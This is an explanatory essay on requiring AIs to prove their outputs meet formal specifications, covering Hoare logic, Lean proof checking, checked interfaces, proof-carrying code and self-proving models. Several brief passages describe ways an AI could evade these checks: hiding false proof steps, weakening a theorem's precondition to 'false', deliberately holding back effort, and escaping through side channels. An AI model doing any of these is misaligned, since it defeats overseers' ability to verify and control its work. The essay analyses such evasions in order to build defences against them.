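# Requiring an AI to prove that its output meets a formal specification

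## Specifications, Hoare triples and proof assistants

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written requirement. In AI safety, it can filter what an AI hands over without anyone having to judge whether the AI has good intentions, which is hard to do for a capable system. The user specifies what a program must do, the AI writes the program and a proof that it does so, and separate software checks the proof. If the check fails, nobody receives the program. The essay *Proofs, Not Prayers* calls this kind of approach "scalable formal oversight". Its example is a calculator app, which the AI would have to build and then prove free of vulnerabilities and unintended behaviour. A less demanding requirement concerns only the values in a program's memory before it starts and after it stops, and the logic for writing such requirements is more than fifty years old.

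### Programs and states

In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces that logic to papers by Alan Turing (1949, on checking a large routine), Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969). All three reason about what a program does to its *state*, meaning the value that each variable holds at a given moment. The chapter *Simple Imperative Programs* in the online textbook *Software Foundations* defines state precisely for a small teaching language, Imp, as a function that gives every variable name a natural number, including names that a program never uses.

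Imp has four constructs that do any work:

- An assignment, `x := e`, computes the expression `e` in the current state and stores the result in `x`.
- A sequence, `c1; c2`, runs `c1` and then runs `c2` in whatever state `c1` left behind.
- A conditional, `if b then c1 else c2`, tests `b` and runs one of the two branches.
- A loop, `while b do c`, tests `b`, runs `c` if the test succeeds, and repeats until the test fails.

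The textbook adds a command `skip`, which does nothing. Imp has no input, output or system calls, so an Imp program can only change the state and cannot open a file or contact a network.

The language is too small to be useful to real programmers, but its size lets seven short rules define what every imp program means. Each rule gives conditions under which a command takes one state to another. For example, the rule for sequences lets `c1; c2` take state s to state s″ if `c1` takes s to some s′ and `c2` takes s′ to s″. The rules give no final state for a loop whose test never fails. The textbook also proves that an imp program started in a given state has at most one possible final state.

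### The Hoare triple

A specification is a formula in a fixed logic that states what a program must do. Here it has two parts. The *precondition* P states what the user assumes of the state before the program runs, and the *postcondition* Q states what must hold of the state after it ends. Put a program c between them and the result is a Hoare triple:

{P} c {Q}

The triple is the claim that if P holds and c runs to its end, then Q holds. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the idea with the braces round the program instead, and later writers moved them. A very small example is

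{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}

which is true. Replace the 4 with a 5 and it becomes false. Replace the precondition with `true`, which every state satisfies, and it also becomes false, because a run that starts with x = 7 ends with x = 8. The original triple survives that run, since it makes no claim about runs that start with x = 7. Written out in full, {P} c {Q} means: for all states s and s′, if P holds of s, and c takes s to s′, then Q holds of s′.

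Hoare's own example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

When x = 17 and y = 5, the program reduces r from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, where it stops with q = 3. The postcondition is r < y and x = r + y × q. Hoare proved that the program meets this postcondition with `true` as the precondition.

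The precondition `true` permits y = 0, in which case the program subtracts zero from r again and again and never stops. The triple is still correct, because it only requires the postcondition to hold if the program ends. Logicians call this *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* adds that the program always ends when it starts in a state satisfying the precondition. Teaching slides from the University of Washington use square brackets for the total version, [P] c [Q]. Hoare's division program is totally correct only under a stronger precondition, y > 0.

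A program that never terminates on any input meets every partial-correctness specification. The chapter *Hoare Logic, Part 1.1* in the textbook Software Foundations includes an example among its exercises, the triple `{true} while true do skip {false}`. No state satisfies `false`, but the triple is valid because the loop never reaches a final state, so no run can refute it. A user who demands only partial correctness from an AI rules out wrong answers but has no assurance of getting any answer.

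Hoare knowingly accepted that his triples do not prove that a program finishes. A program can fail to finish because it loops forever, but also because it runs out of storage, exceeds the range of numbers the machine can hold, or hits an operating system time limit. A proof that ruled out all of these would depend on the details of a particular computer. Apart from proofs that a program avoids infinite loops, he thought it was probably better to prove that the result is correct if the program finishes, and to rely on the machine to give a warning if it has to stop the program early.

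### Names for the starting values

A postcondition describes the final state only, and this creates a problem that beginners tend to miss. Consider this program, offered as a solution to the division task:

```
x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0
```

At the end r < y, since 0 < 1, and x = r + y × q, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. The program therefore satisfies Hoare's postcondition from every starting state. It also always terminates, so it is totally correct, unlike the program that actually does the division. But it overwrites the original values of x and y instead of dividing them.

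The repair is to give the starting values names of their own. Let a stand for the value that x has at the start and b for the value of y:

{x = a and y = b} c {r < b and a = r + b × q}

The user now demands this triple for every choice of a and b. The overwriting program fails it, because with a = 17 and b = 5 the postcondition becomes 17 = 0 + 5 × 0, which is false. Because a and b belong to the logic and not to the program, no assignment in imp can read or change them. Some requirements, such as "exchange the values of x and y", cannot be written as a triple without such names. With them, the precondition is x = a and y = b, and the postcondition is x = b and y = a.

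### Proof assistants

Hoare called formal proofs "excessively tedious", and his proof for the division program takes twelve numbered lines, plus two lemmas. People make mistakes in such work, and an AI with something to gain could hide a false step in it. A *proof assistant* is software in which people or machines write statements and proofs in a formal language. It checks every step, so the proof doesn't need a careful reader. *Software Foundations* uses Coq, now renamed Rocq. The main proof assistant in AI work is Lean, which is also a programming language. The definitions carry over easily to Lean. *A Denotational Semantics for IMP* defines imp and the partial-correctness triple there, and treats an assertion as a function from states to propositions.

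*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a small example. A function `enc` encrypts a one-bit message m with a one-bit key k, returning 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The *statement* is that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the message: for all m and k, enc (enc m k) k = m. The *proof script* is a one-line instruction to split into cases on m and then on k, and to settle each of the four cases by calculation. Lean runs the script to build a *proof term*, which is a fully explicit proof. The *kernel*, a small program inside Lean, then checks the term, and Lean accepts the proof if and only if this check succeeds.

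The kernel can do this mechanically because Lean represents every statement as a type, in the way that "whole number" is a type in programming, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that turns each n into a proof of P(n). Checking a proof is therefore like the check a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a word. The kernel works through the proof piece by piece, computes the type of each piece, and compares the result with the statement. It doesn't have to search for anything or judge whether an argument is convincing.

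The hard part is finding the term, and it does not matter how it is found. The commands in a proof script, known as tactics, can carry out elaborate searches and can contain bugs. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces a term for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic does not endanger the soundness of the system. The same is true of an AI's guesses. *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept separate so that users can work in a large, convenient system and still produce proofs that others can verify without trusting that system. Freer and Subramanian put the standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. Kernels can also have bugs, which is why several independent ones exist.

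Lean accepts some statements, called *axioms*, without proof. It has three standard ones. The first treats logically equivalent propositions as equal, the second governs new types formed by treating some elements of an existing type as equal, and the third lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type. Users may declare others, but Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine every proof that relies on them. Lean therefore records which axioms each proof uses. The record also reveals unfinished proofs, because a `sorry` written in place of a missing proof appears there as an extra axiom.

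A proof can be much harder to find than to check, as the Riemann hypothesis showed in November 2026. This conjecture about prime numbers had resisted mathematicians since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, found with AI, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled, that the theorem in it was exactly that statement, and that several kernels accepted the proof. None of this required anybody to follow the argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that one independent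 kernel checked the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

### Proofs and tests

Most programmers rely on testing rather than proof. As Hoare described in 1969, they try the program on particular cases, repair it when the results look wrong, and come to believe that it always works after trying a reasonably wide variety of cases. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so no one can test more than a tiny fraction of them. That is often enough to catch ordinary mistakes, because a careless error tends to affect many inputs. Testing is much less reassuring if the program's author might be working against the user. Such an author can write code that behaves correctly except when x = 48,213,907, and the code will pass any test suite that omits this value.

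A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs when the inputs have structure. Software Foundations gives the example of a function that simplifies arithmetic expressions by deleting additions of zero. It tests the function on one expression, then proves by induction that the function preserves the value of every expression. Expressions are built from constants by addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the proof only has to show that the claim holds for any constant and that, if it holds for two expressions, it also holds for their sum, difference and product.

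The same holds for larger programs. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers described how a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The converted program passed its test suite, and the AI then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data, at any compression level, returns the original, provided the data fit within whatever limit is set on output size. The size condition is the precondition, and getting the original back is the postcondition. Proof has also caught bugs that testing missed. Freer and Subramanian mention four that were uncovered by work on a Lean model of Cedar, the system Amazon's cloud service uses to decide who may access what.

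### Two gaps

A program can fail its user by not meeting its specification, or by meeting a specification that omits or misdescribes something the user needed.

An accepted proof shows that a program meets its specification, provided the program behaves as the language definition says it does. Hoare added that the compiler and the hardware must conform to the axioms used in the proof, though he thought this could also be proved, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt.

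The *world–specification gap* is the difference between what a specification says and what the user needs to be true in the world. Proving that a program meets its specification does not narrow this gap. For example, a payroll program may be proved to satisfy the postcondition that pay equals hours times rate, but an employee could still be paid the wrong amount because the law requires a higher rate for overtime or a clerk entered last month's hours. Hoare acknowledged this limit in his paper, writing that the most important property of a program is whether it carries out its user's intentions, and that his methods apply *if* those intentions can be stated rigorously as assertions about the values of variables. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same point about Lean, which can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended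 statement". Freer and Subramanian call this danger specification risk and leave the human responsible for it.

Some people hope to extend formal specifications to the physical world. One comment on the LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that physics and engineering already have precise models of fluids, materials and machines, and that researchers have begun to write such models in Lean. A specification could then cover the load on a beam as well as the value of a variable. This would be a real gain, since users could specify many more of the things they care about. But the model still has to be matched to the real beam by measurement, which a kernel cannot check.

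## How the interface between user and AI works

Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer at the contractor Forall LLC, built a prototype in which a language model can hand over a program only with a proof that Lean accepts. Dougherty named it *formal confinement* after Butler Lampson's 1973 confinement problem, which is how to stop programs from leaking data. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* summarizes the design as "Specifications are the interface". In this kind of arrangement, called a *checked interface*, an AI can affect the world only through code that it has proved correct against a specification written by its overseers.

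### The protocol

The programs are in imp, and one exchange runs as follows:

1. The user writes a precondition P and a postcondition Q in Lean.
2. The model reads both and writes an imp program c.
3. The software around the model assembles the Hoare triple {P} c {Q} as a Lean theorem with its proof missing.
4. The model writes a proof.
5. Lean checks the proof. If the check fails, the error messages go back to the model, which can revise the proof or write a different program.
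6. If the check succeeds, the software releases c to the user.

Dougherty's follow-up essay, *please measure verification burden*, treats writing the program and proving the triple as separate jobs, each done by a language model working in a loop. Dougherty reports that the proofs cost between 1.5 and 4.2 times as much as the programs, but neither essay specifies the models, the tasks or the number of attempts allowed.

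The user's side controls P and Q, the definitions of imp and of the Hoare triple, and the software that releases or withholds the output. The model writes only the program and the proof. If it could also edit the theorem, it could replace the user's precondition with `false`. Every program would then satisfy the triple, because no run starts in a state that satisfies `false`. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show that the program meets the user's specification.

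In *PROVE-RT* (2026), a language model writes Rocq proofs about real-time software. The model receives a script with a gap where a proof should go, and fills the gap. A separate checker treats any edit outside the gap as invalid. Even if the result compiles, the checker rejects it if the model has changed the original problem, introduced unsupported facts, or moved the hard part of the argument into a new lemma elsewhere. A checked interface gets much of the same protection if its own software writes the theorem statement and accepts only a program and a proof from the model.

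When Lean rejects a proof, the program may be wrong, in which case no proof exists, or it may be right and the model has not found the proof. The error messages often don't show which. Dougherty notes that there is no very principled way to tell an almost finished proof from one that is far off. In practice somebody has to limit the number of attempts, and a user who reaches the limit learns only that this model failed at this task. This makes the interface less useful but not less safe. It also means the interface can't force an AI to do the work if it deliberately holds back effort.

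Every step can be done without looking inside the model. Other researchers have tried to prove things about neural networks directly, but Dougherty considers this a dead end. He cites Compact Proofs, a 2024 project by Gross and others on very small transformers (the type of network behind language models). Even on a toy problem, the computation needed for a proof grew almost as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width multiplied it by nearly eight. Checking the output avoids this increase because a larger model does not have to write a larger program.

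Proving a program correct usually takes more work than writing it, so it matters who writes the proof. Research on controlling untrusted AI generally assumes that the overseers have less computing power than the AI, but they would need more than the AI if they had to write the proofs. In a checked interface, the AI writes the proofs and the overseers only run the checker, which a laptop should be able to do. Dougherty compares this to the way companies that sell software to federally insured banks have to pay for their own security audits.

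He also admits that the approach depends on AI becoming far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe. He thinks an arbitrarily capable system could probably still escape through side channels, which are ways for information to leave a system other than through its declared output, such as its running time.

### An example: the larger of two numbers

Suppose a user wants the larger of two natural numbers. The program will find them in x and y, and should leave the answer in z. With a and b as names for the starting values, the precondition is

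x = a and y = b

and the postcondition is

z ≥ a and z ≥ b and (z = a or z = b).

So z must be at least as large as each number and must also equal one of them, since otherwise `z := x + y` would pass. In Lean, where a state is a function from variable names to numbers, the user could write:

```
def pre (a b : Nat) : State → Prop :=
  fun s => s "x" = a ∧ s "y" = b

def post (a b : Nat) : State → Prop :=
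  fun s => s "z" ≥ a ∧ s "z" ≥ b ∧ (s "z" = a ∨ s "z" = b)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The model replies with a program:

```
if x ≤ y then z := y else z := x
```

The surrounding software then poses the theorem, in which `prog` stands for the model's program and `Triple` for the definition of a Hoare triple:

```
theorem max_correct (a b : Nat) :
  Triple (pre a b) prog (post a b)
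```

This covers every choice of a and b at once. To prove it, take any a and b, and any starting state in which x = a and y = b. The program's test compares a with b, so there are two cases.

If a ≤ b, the test succeeds and the program sets z to b. Then z ≥ a because b ≥ a, and both z ≥ b and the last condition hold because z = b.

If a > b, the test fails and the program sets z to a. Then z ≥ a because the two are equal, z ≥ b because a > b, and the last condition holds because z = a.

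Every pair of natural numbers falls under one of these cases, so the proof is complete. The program has no loop, so it always ends, which makes it totally correct as well.

Suppose the model had swapped the branches and written `if x ≤ y then z := x else z := y`. When a ≤ b, this program sets z to a, and the postcondition then requires a ≥ b. Lean would show the model an unproved goal, a ≥ b, next to the assumption a ≤ b. No proof script can prove this goal, because it is false when a = 3 and b = 8. A capable model would trace the failure to the program and swap the branches back. It would then have to prove a new theorem, because the theorem contains the program. For the same reason, the model can't use a proof about one program to get another released.

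The user doesn't need to read the program or have a particular one in mind. The model could instead have returned `z := x; if z ≤ y then z := y else skip`, with a slightly different proof, and Lean would have accepted it.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, George Necula introduced the idea that the supplier of a program should prove it safe, which he called *proof-carrying code*. He had in mind an operating system or server that receives machine code from an untrusted source. One existing defence was to accept only code digitally signed by a known author, but a signature only shows where the code came from, and trusted authors make mistakes and occasionally turn malicious. Another defence was to edit the incoming code to make it safe.

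Necula had the recipient, or *code consumer*, define a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read or write. The *code producer* sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the consumer checks the proof with a simple, fast validator. The consumer doesn't have to trust the producer or the network that carried the program. If someone alters the program on the way, it passes the check only if the proof fits the altered version, in which case that version also obeys the policy.

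Dougherty's prototype divides the work in the same way, with the AI as producer and Lean as validator, but it requires a different kind of proof. Early proof-carrying code proved general properties such as memory safety, which a program can satisfy while computing the wrong answer. A Hoare triple can specify the right answer, as it does for the maximum. However, the user has to write a new specification for each task, whereas one safety policy can cover every incoming program.

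Somebody also has to write the proofs, and language models have made this much easier. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, used a template and human guidance to develop a substantial Rocq proof that one stage of a compiler is correct.

### Preconditions on dangerous calls

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, adapted Necula's idea to code completion, where a model finishes code that a programmer has started. Their opening example is a function that GitHub Copilot completed in September 2023. The programmer asked in a comment for a public encryption key, and Copilot wrote code that returned the private one.

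Most programmers cannot write specifications in formal logic, so Kamran and colleagues ask them only to pick safety properties from a list. A property might be that no file path contains `..`, or that the program writes only to files ending in .txt or .md. The programmer can reuse the same choice for any number of completions.

The method assumes that a program can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of functions. In the prototype, these are the file operations Open, Join, Read, Write, Copy, Flush and Seek. A component called the verification condition generator translates the chosen property into preconditions on these functions. The preconditions must ensure that the property holds throughout any call that satisfies them. The model must write code in which every call provably satisfies its precondition. The verifier can check each call separately, so it can handle an incomplete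 program.

The prototype uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes conditions alongside the code, and the verifier tries to find the proof itself, so the model has less to write than it would in Lean. When verification fails, the model receives the errors and the lines that caused them, and it has five attempts in all.

Kamran and colleagues tested the prototype on one task, a function that adds a filename to the directory `/home/user/documents/`. A filename like `../../etc/passwd` is dangerous because each `..` moves up one directory, so the resulting path can lead to a sensitive file elsewhere. Security engineers call this *path traversal*. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a Python version without mentioning safety, it joined the directory to the filename without any check. Under their framework, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed verification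 on the first attempt. This took about 3,350 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and cost about 11 cents.

But the Dafny version doesn't check the filename either. The model gave its new function preconditions that require the filename to be non-empty, valid, short enough and free of dangerous patterns. The code that calls the function must therefore ensure that the filename meets these conditions. If that code is also in Dafny, the verifier will require a proof that it does, and some program will have to test the filename. If the filename comes from unverified code, the filename may never be tested. The proof is still useful, but it establishes less than a proof about a function that handles any filename.

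Letting the model write preconditions creates another risk, because a function passes verification whatever it does if no input can satisfy its precondition. Kamran and colleagues checked for such preconditions by adding `assert false` to the function's body, which Dafny would accept only if no run could reach that line. Dougherty's protocol avoids the problem by leaving the precondition to the user.

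The prototype was also less automatic than the design. The researchers wrote the preconditions on Join by hand, although they thought software could have written them in this case. They also read the finished function to check that it did its job, because a function could satisfy the safety properties without doing so. They tested only one easy task, with a model released in 2023, and conclude only that the approach is feasible.

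### Certificates for single answers

So far the proofs have been about programs, and a proof about a program covers every input that the precondition allows. Often a user wants only one answer. Suppose an AI reports that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. The user could ask for a program that computes greatest common divisors, with a proof that it always works, and then run it. But there is an easier way to check, because the AI can add that

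212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, and 53 = 212 − 159.

The first two equations show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that no common divisor can be larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, which is 53. The user needs only a little arithmetic to check the answer and doesn't have to know how the AI found it.

Computer scientists call an algorithm that supplies evidence for each of its answers a *certifying algorithm*, and the evidence a *certificate* or *witness*. For example, a program can test whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that every link joins a red point to a blue one. If they can, the program returns the colouring. If they cannot, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of links, because the colours cannot alternate around such a loop. Either certificate is easy to check, even when it was hard to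 find.

To put the difference formally, let P(x) be the precondition on an input x and Q(x, y) the requirement on an output y. A proof about a program c that always ends establishes

for every x, if P(x) then Q(x, c(x)).

A certificate w for an answer y₀ to one input x₀ shows only that Q(x₀, y₀) holds. To use certificates, the user needs a checking procedure W and a one-time proof that Q(x, y) holds whenever W accepts x, y and w. For greatest common divisors, that proof extends the short argument about differences to sums of multiples.

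Every answer needs its own certificate, while a program has to be proved correct only once. But the certificate applies to the answer the user received. If a compiler bug or a faulty chip corrupted the AI's calculation, checking the answer would reveal the error, provided the checker itself ran properly, whereas a proof about the source code would not. A checked interface can also handle single answers as a special case. For example, the user can set the precondition to `true` and ask for a program that leaves the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 in z, and the model can return `z := 53`.

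*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches Lean certificates to individual calls of a language model. The certificates verify calculations based on the model's output, such as the calculation that claims with supporting evidence make up exactly 82.3% of an answer's total weight. They do not show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, which would require a formal description of the world. They also rely on unproved assumptions, such as that another model correctly judged which documents support which claims.

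One family of these certificates is for agents (AI systems that take actions) and sets a precondition and a postcondition for each step. Koomullil tried it on a sandboxed file system with deliberately unsafe actions mixed in. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, against a target of 95%, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. It blocked none of the legitimate deletions and similar operations. It missed the target because the conditions did not cover some of the dangers, not because of errors in the proofs.

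### Models that learn to prove their answers

A model can often give the right answer without being able to produce a certificate for it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) investigates how to train a model to do both. Its opening example is a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Knowing that the model scores 90% on algebra tests doesn't tell the student whether 42 is right.

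They assume a task with one correct answer for each input, and a *verifier*, which is an efficient algorithm that a person has written for that task. The model gives its answer, and the verifier may then question it over several rounds before accepting or rejecting. This is an *interactive proof*, a concept from theoretical computer science that dates from 1985. Handing a proof to Lean is the simple case in which the verifier asks no questions. The verifier must have two properties:

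- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover that can always get the verifier to accept the correct answer, whatever the input.
- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

Soundness holds even against a prover that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. It is a property of the verifier alone, so a badly trained or malicious model can't weaken it. Training can change the model's *verifiability*, the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer when the input comes from a chosen distribution. A model with verifiability β gives correct answers with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. Amit and colleagues call such a model β-*Self-Proving*.

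Verifiability is an average over inputs, so a user can't be sure of getting an acceptable proof for a particular question. But soundness applies to every input, so if the model does produce an acceptable proof, the user can rely on the answer, up to the error s, even if the question is unlike anything in the model's training.

The researchers' main training method, Transcript Learning, trains the model to imitate exchanges in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. A second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, lets the model make its own attempts and updates it only on those the verifier accepts. This second method doesn't need good examples, but the model can't learn unless some of its early attempts succeed, so the researchers used Transcript Learning first.

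They tested both methods on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, with a very small transformer of 6.3 million parameters. For inputs x₁ and x₂ and an answer y, the proof is a pair of whole numbers u and v, possibly negative, such that u × x₁ + v × x₂ = y. For 212 and 159 the pair is 1 and −1. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer in this task, so s = 0. The results on 1,000 new pairs were:

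| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, 38.5% of the answers were correct but lacked a valid proof, so a user who required proofs would have rejected them. Verifier feedback recovered almost half of these, but it took millions of training steps. Showing the model some of the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding u and v, worked much better. The model could then also prove answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed.

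The method requires someone to first write a sound verifier for the task, and the researchers had to train a separate model for each task. Their proof that Transcript Learning converges relies on conditions that real neural networks generally don't meet.

### Later uses of the idea

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. By then, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a relative of the paper's second training method, was widely used. It trains large language models on tasks where software can check the result. Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their method, with an added term that limits how far the model changes. But most of the guarantee is lost if the verifier is used only in training. A model trained with a verifier may be right more often, but its user has no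 proof that any particular answer is correct unless someone runs the verifier on that answer too.

A verifier can be written by hand only where somebody can define a correct answer precisely, so other researchers have replaced the handwritten verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are trained models. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) reverses the arrangement of Amit and colleagues by keeping the model that generates the answers fixed and training a verifier to judge each step of its reasoning. Its guarantees are meant to hold even if an adversary wrote the steps. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who may make mistakes, so the soundness of the check can no longer be assumed.

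Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, keep a precise verifier but let the task include questions that only a human or an outside database (an *oracle*) can answer. They want the AI to do a long piece of work that depends on many human judgements, and the verifier to confirm it by asking for only a few of them. Earlier work had proved this impossible in general, because if the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

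Chen and colleagues show that the verifier can check just a sample of the judgements when the task is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements change. The number of judgements the verifier needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one of them has little value. They also have a protocol for oracles with a special algebraic structure, in which the verifier asks only one question, but it is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

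The robustness condition excludes some of the cases where people would most want such a check, including one that Chen and colleagues use as motivation, in which an AI drafts a long legal contract and every passage has to be correct. If a contract has n clauses and one bad clause makes it unacceptable, a single changed judgement can reverse the verdict. So ε has to be smaller than 1/n, and the verifier needs about n judgements, as many as it would take to read the whole contract. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by taking the majority view of several people. That protects against careless reviewers, but it doesn't reduce the work. If k people judge each clause, changing about k/2 of the n × k judgements can still reverse the verdict on one clause. This is a fraction of about 1/(2n), so the number of judgements the verifier needs still grows in proportion to the length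 of the contract.

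## How the AI builds the proof, and what it costs

The program that finds the larger of two numbers had no loop, so two cases were enough to prove it correct. Most useful programs have loops, and a proof by cases can't cover a loop that may run any number of times. The standard method, which goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper, has a rule for each construct of imp and one more for joining the pieces. Together, these rules turn a triple into ordinary claims about numbers.

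### The Hoare rules

- *Assignment*: {Q[e/x]} x := e {Q}.
- *Sequence*: if {P} c1 {R} and {R} c2 {Q}, then {P} c1; c2 {Q}.
- *Conditional*: if {P and b} c1 {Q} and {P and not b} c2 {Q}, then {P} if b then c1 else c2 {Q}.
- *Loop*: if {I and b} c {I}, then {I} while b do c {I and not b}.
- *Consequence*: if P implies P′, {P′} c {Q′} holds, and Q′ implies Q, then {P} c {Q}.

In the assignment rule, Q[e/x] means Q with every x replaced by the expression e. The rule works backwards from Q, the condition that must hold after the assignment. Because x takes its new value from e, whatever Q requires of x after the assignment must be true of e before it. For example, suppose z = 8 must hold after `z := z + 1`. Replacing z with z + 1 gives z + 1 = 8, so z must be 7 beforehand.

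The consequence rule connects the conditions such calculations produce to the ones the user wrote. It allows a proof to rely on less than the user's precondition and establish more than the user's postcondition.

For the maximum program, the conditional rule splits the triple into one triple for each branch. In the branch `z := y`, the assignment rule replaces z with y in the postcondition, and the consequence rule leaves this to prove:

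if x = a and y = b and x ≤ y, then y ≥ a and y ≥ b and (y = a or y = b).

The other branch leaves a similar claim, with x > y as the assumption and x in place of z. Neither claim involves a program, and simple arithmetic settles both.

A sequence needs an assertion R that holds between its two commands. Software can compute R by working backwards from Q through c2, so it can do the whole reduction for a program without loops. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind for Boole, a small programming language embedded in Lean. The tool takes certain loop-free paths through a program and writes, for each, the Lean goal of proving that if the path's precondition holds at its start, its postcondition holds at its end.

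In Lean, each rule is a theorem that somebody proves once from the definitions of imp and the triple, so nobody has to take the rules on trust either.

### Loop invariants

Working backwards fails at a loop because each pass through the body adds another round of substitution, and the number of passes depends on the input. The loop rule avoids this with an *invariant*, the assertion I, which holds at the start of every pass, however many there are.

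The following program adds x to y in steps of one:

```
z := y;
while x ≠ 0 do (x := x − 1; z := z + 1)
```

The precondition is x = a and y = b, and the postcondition is z = a + b. Each pass takes one from x and adds one to z, so their sum stays the same, and the invariant is x + z = a + b. With a = 3 and b = 4 the run goes like this:

| Moment | x | z | x + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop begins | 3 | 4 | 7 |
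| After pass 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| After pass 3, loop stops | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In the middle of each pass, after x has gone down but before z has gone up, the sum is 6. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because the rule requires the invariant to hold only at the beginning and end of a pass.

The table covers one pair of numbers. To cover all of them, the rules leave three claims to prove:

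1. On entry: if x = a and y = b, then x + y = a + b. (The assignment `z := y` has put y in place of z in the invariant.)
2. On each pass: if x + z = a + b and x ≠ 0, then (x − 1) + (z + 1) = a + b.
3. On exit: if x + z = a + b and x = 0, then z = a + b.

All three are true, and the last one establishes the postcondition. The claim about each pass depends on the loop's test. Variables in imp hold natural numbers, and in imp 0 − 1 equals 0, so a pass that began with x = 0 would increase z without decreasing x.

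This establishes only partial correctness. For total correctness, the proof must also include a quantity, such as x here, that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever.

The rules don't show how to find the invariant, and plausible candidates often fail. The postcondition z = a + b fails because it is false when the loop begins and z is still 4. The assertion `true` holds on every pass, but it lets us conclude only that x = 0 at the end. The assertion z ≤ a + b holds at the start of every pass in every run, but it can't be proved by itself. If we know only that z ≤ a + b, z might already equal a + b while x is still above zero, and the next pass would then make the assertion false. The invariant therefore has to mention x, even though the postcondition doesn't.

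*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier. The program adds up the numbers from 1 to n, with i counting the passes and s holding the total so far. One invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2, which is the postcondition with i in place of n. The other is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, which has to be stated even though it looks obvious. The loop runs while i < n, so its ending establishes only that i ≥ n, and the verifier also needs i ≤ n to conclude that i equals n.

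No algorithm can find invariants for every loop. The triple {true} c {false} holds exactly when c never ends, so a method that always found a suitable invariant, or correctly reported that none existed, would also decide which programs run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. The remaining option is to guess from experience of similar loops, which a language model can do. A bad guess is harmless because at least one of the three claims will fail.

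### Verification burden

Dougherty's figures of 1.5 to 4.2 measure the *verification burden*, the cost of the proof divided by the cost of the program. If a model uses 2,000 tokens to write a program, the proof takes another 3,000 to 8,400, for a total of 5,000 to 10,400. A competitor who skips the proofs could therefore produce 2.5 to 5.2 programs for the price of each proved one. This matters even when tokens are very cheap, because the ratio can stay the same as their price falls.

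The work of verifying a large program by hand is usually measured in lines of proof. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. A line count of the finished proof leaves out failed attempts, which a token count can include.

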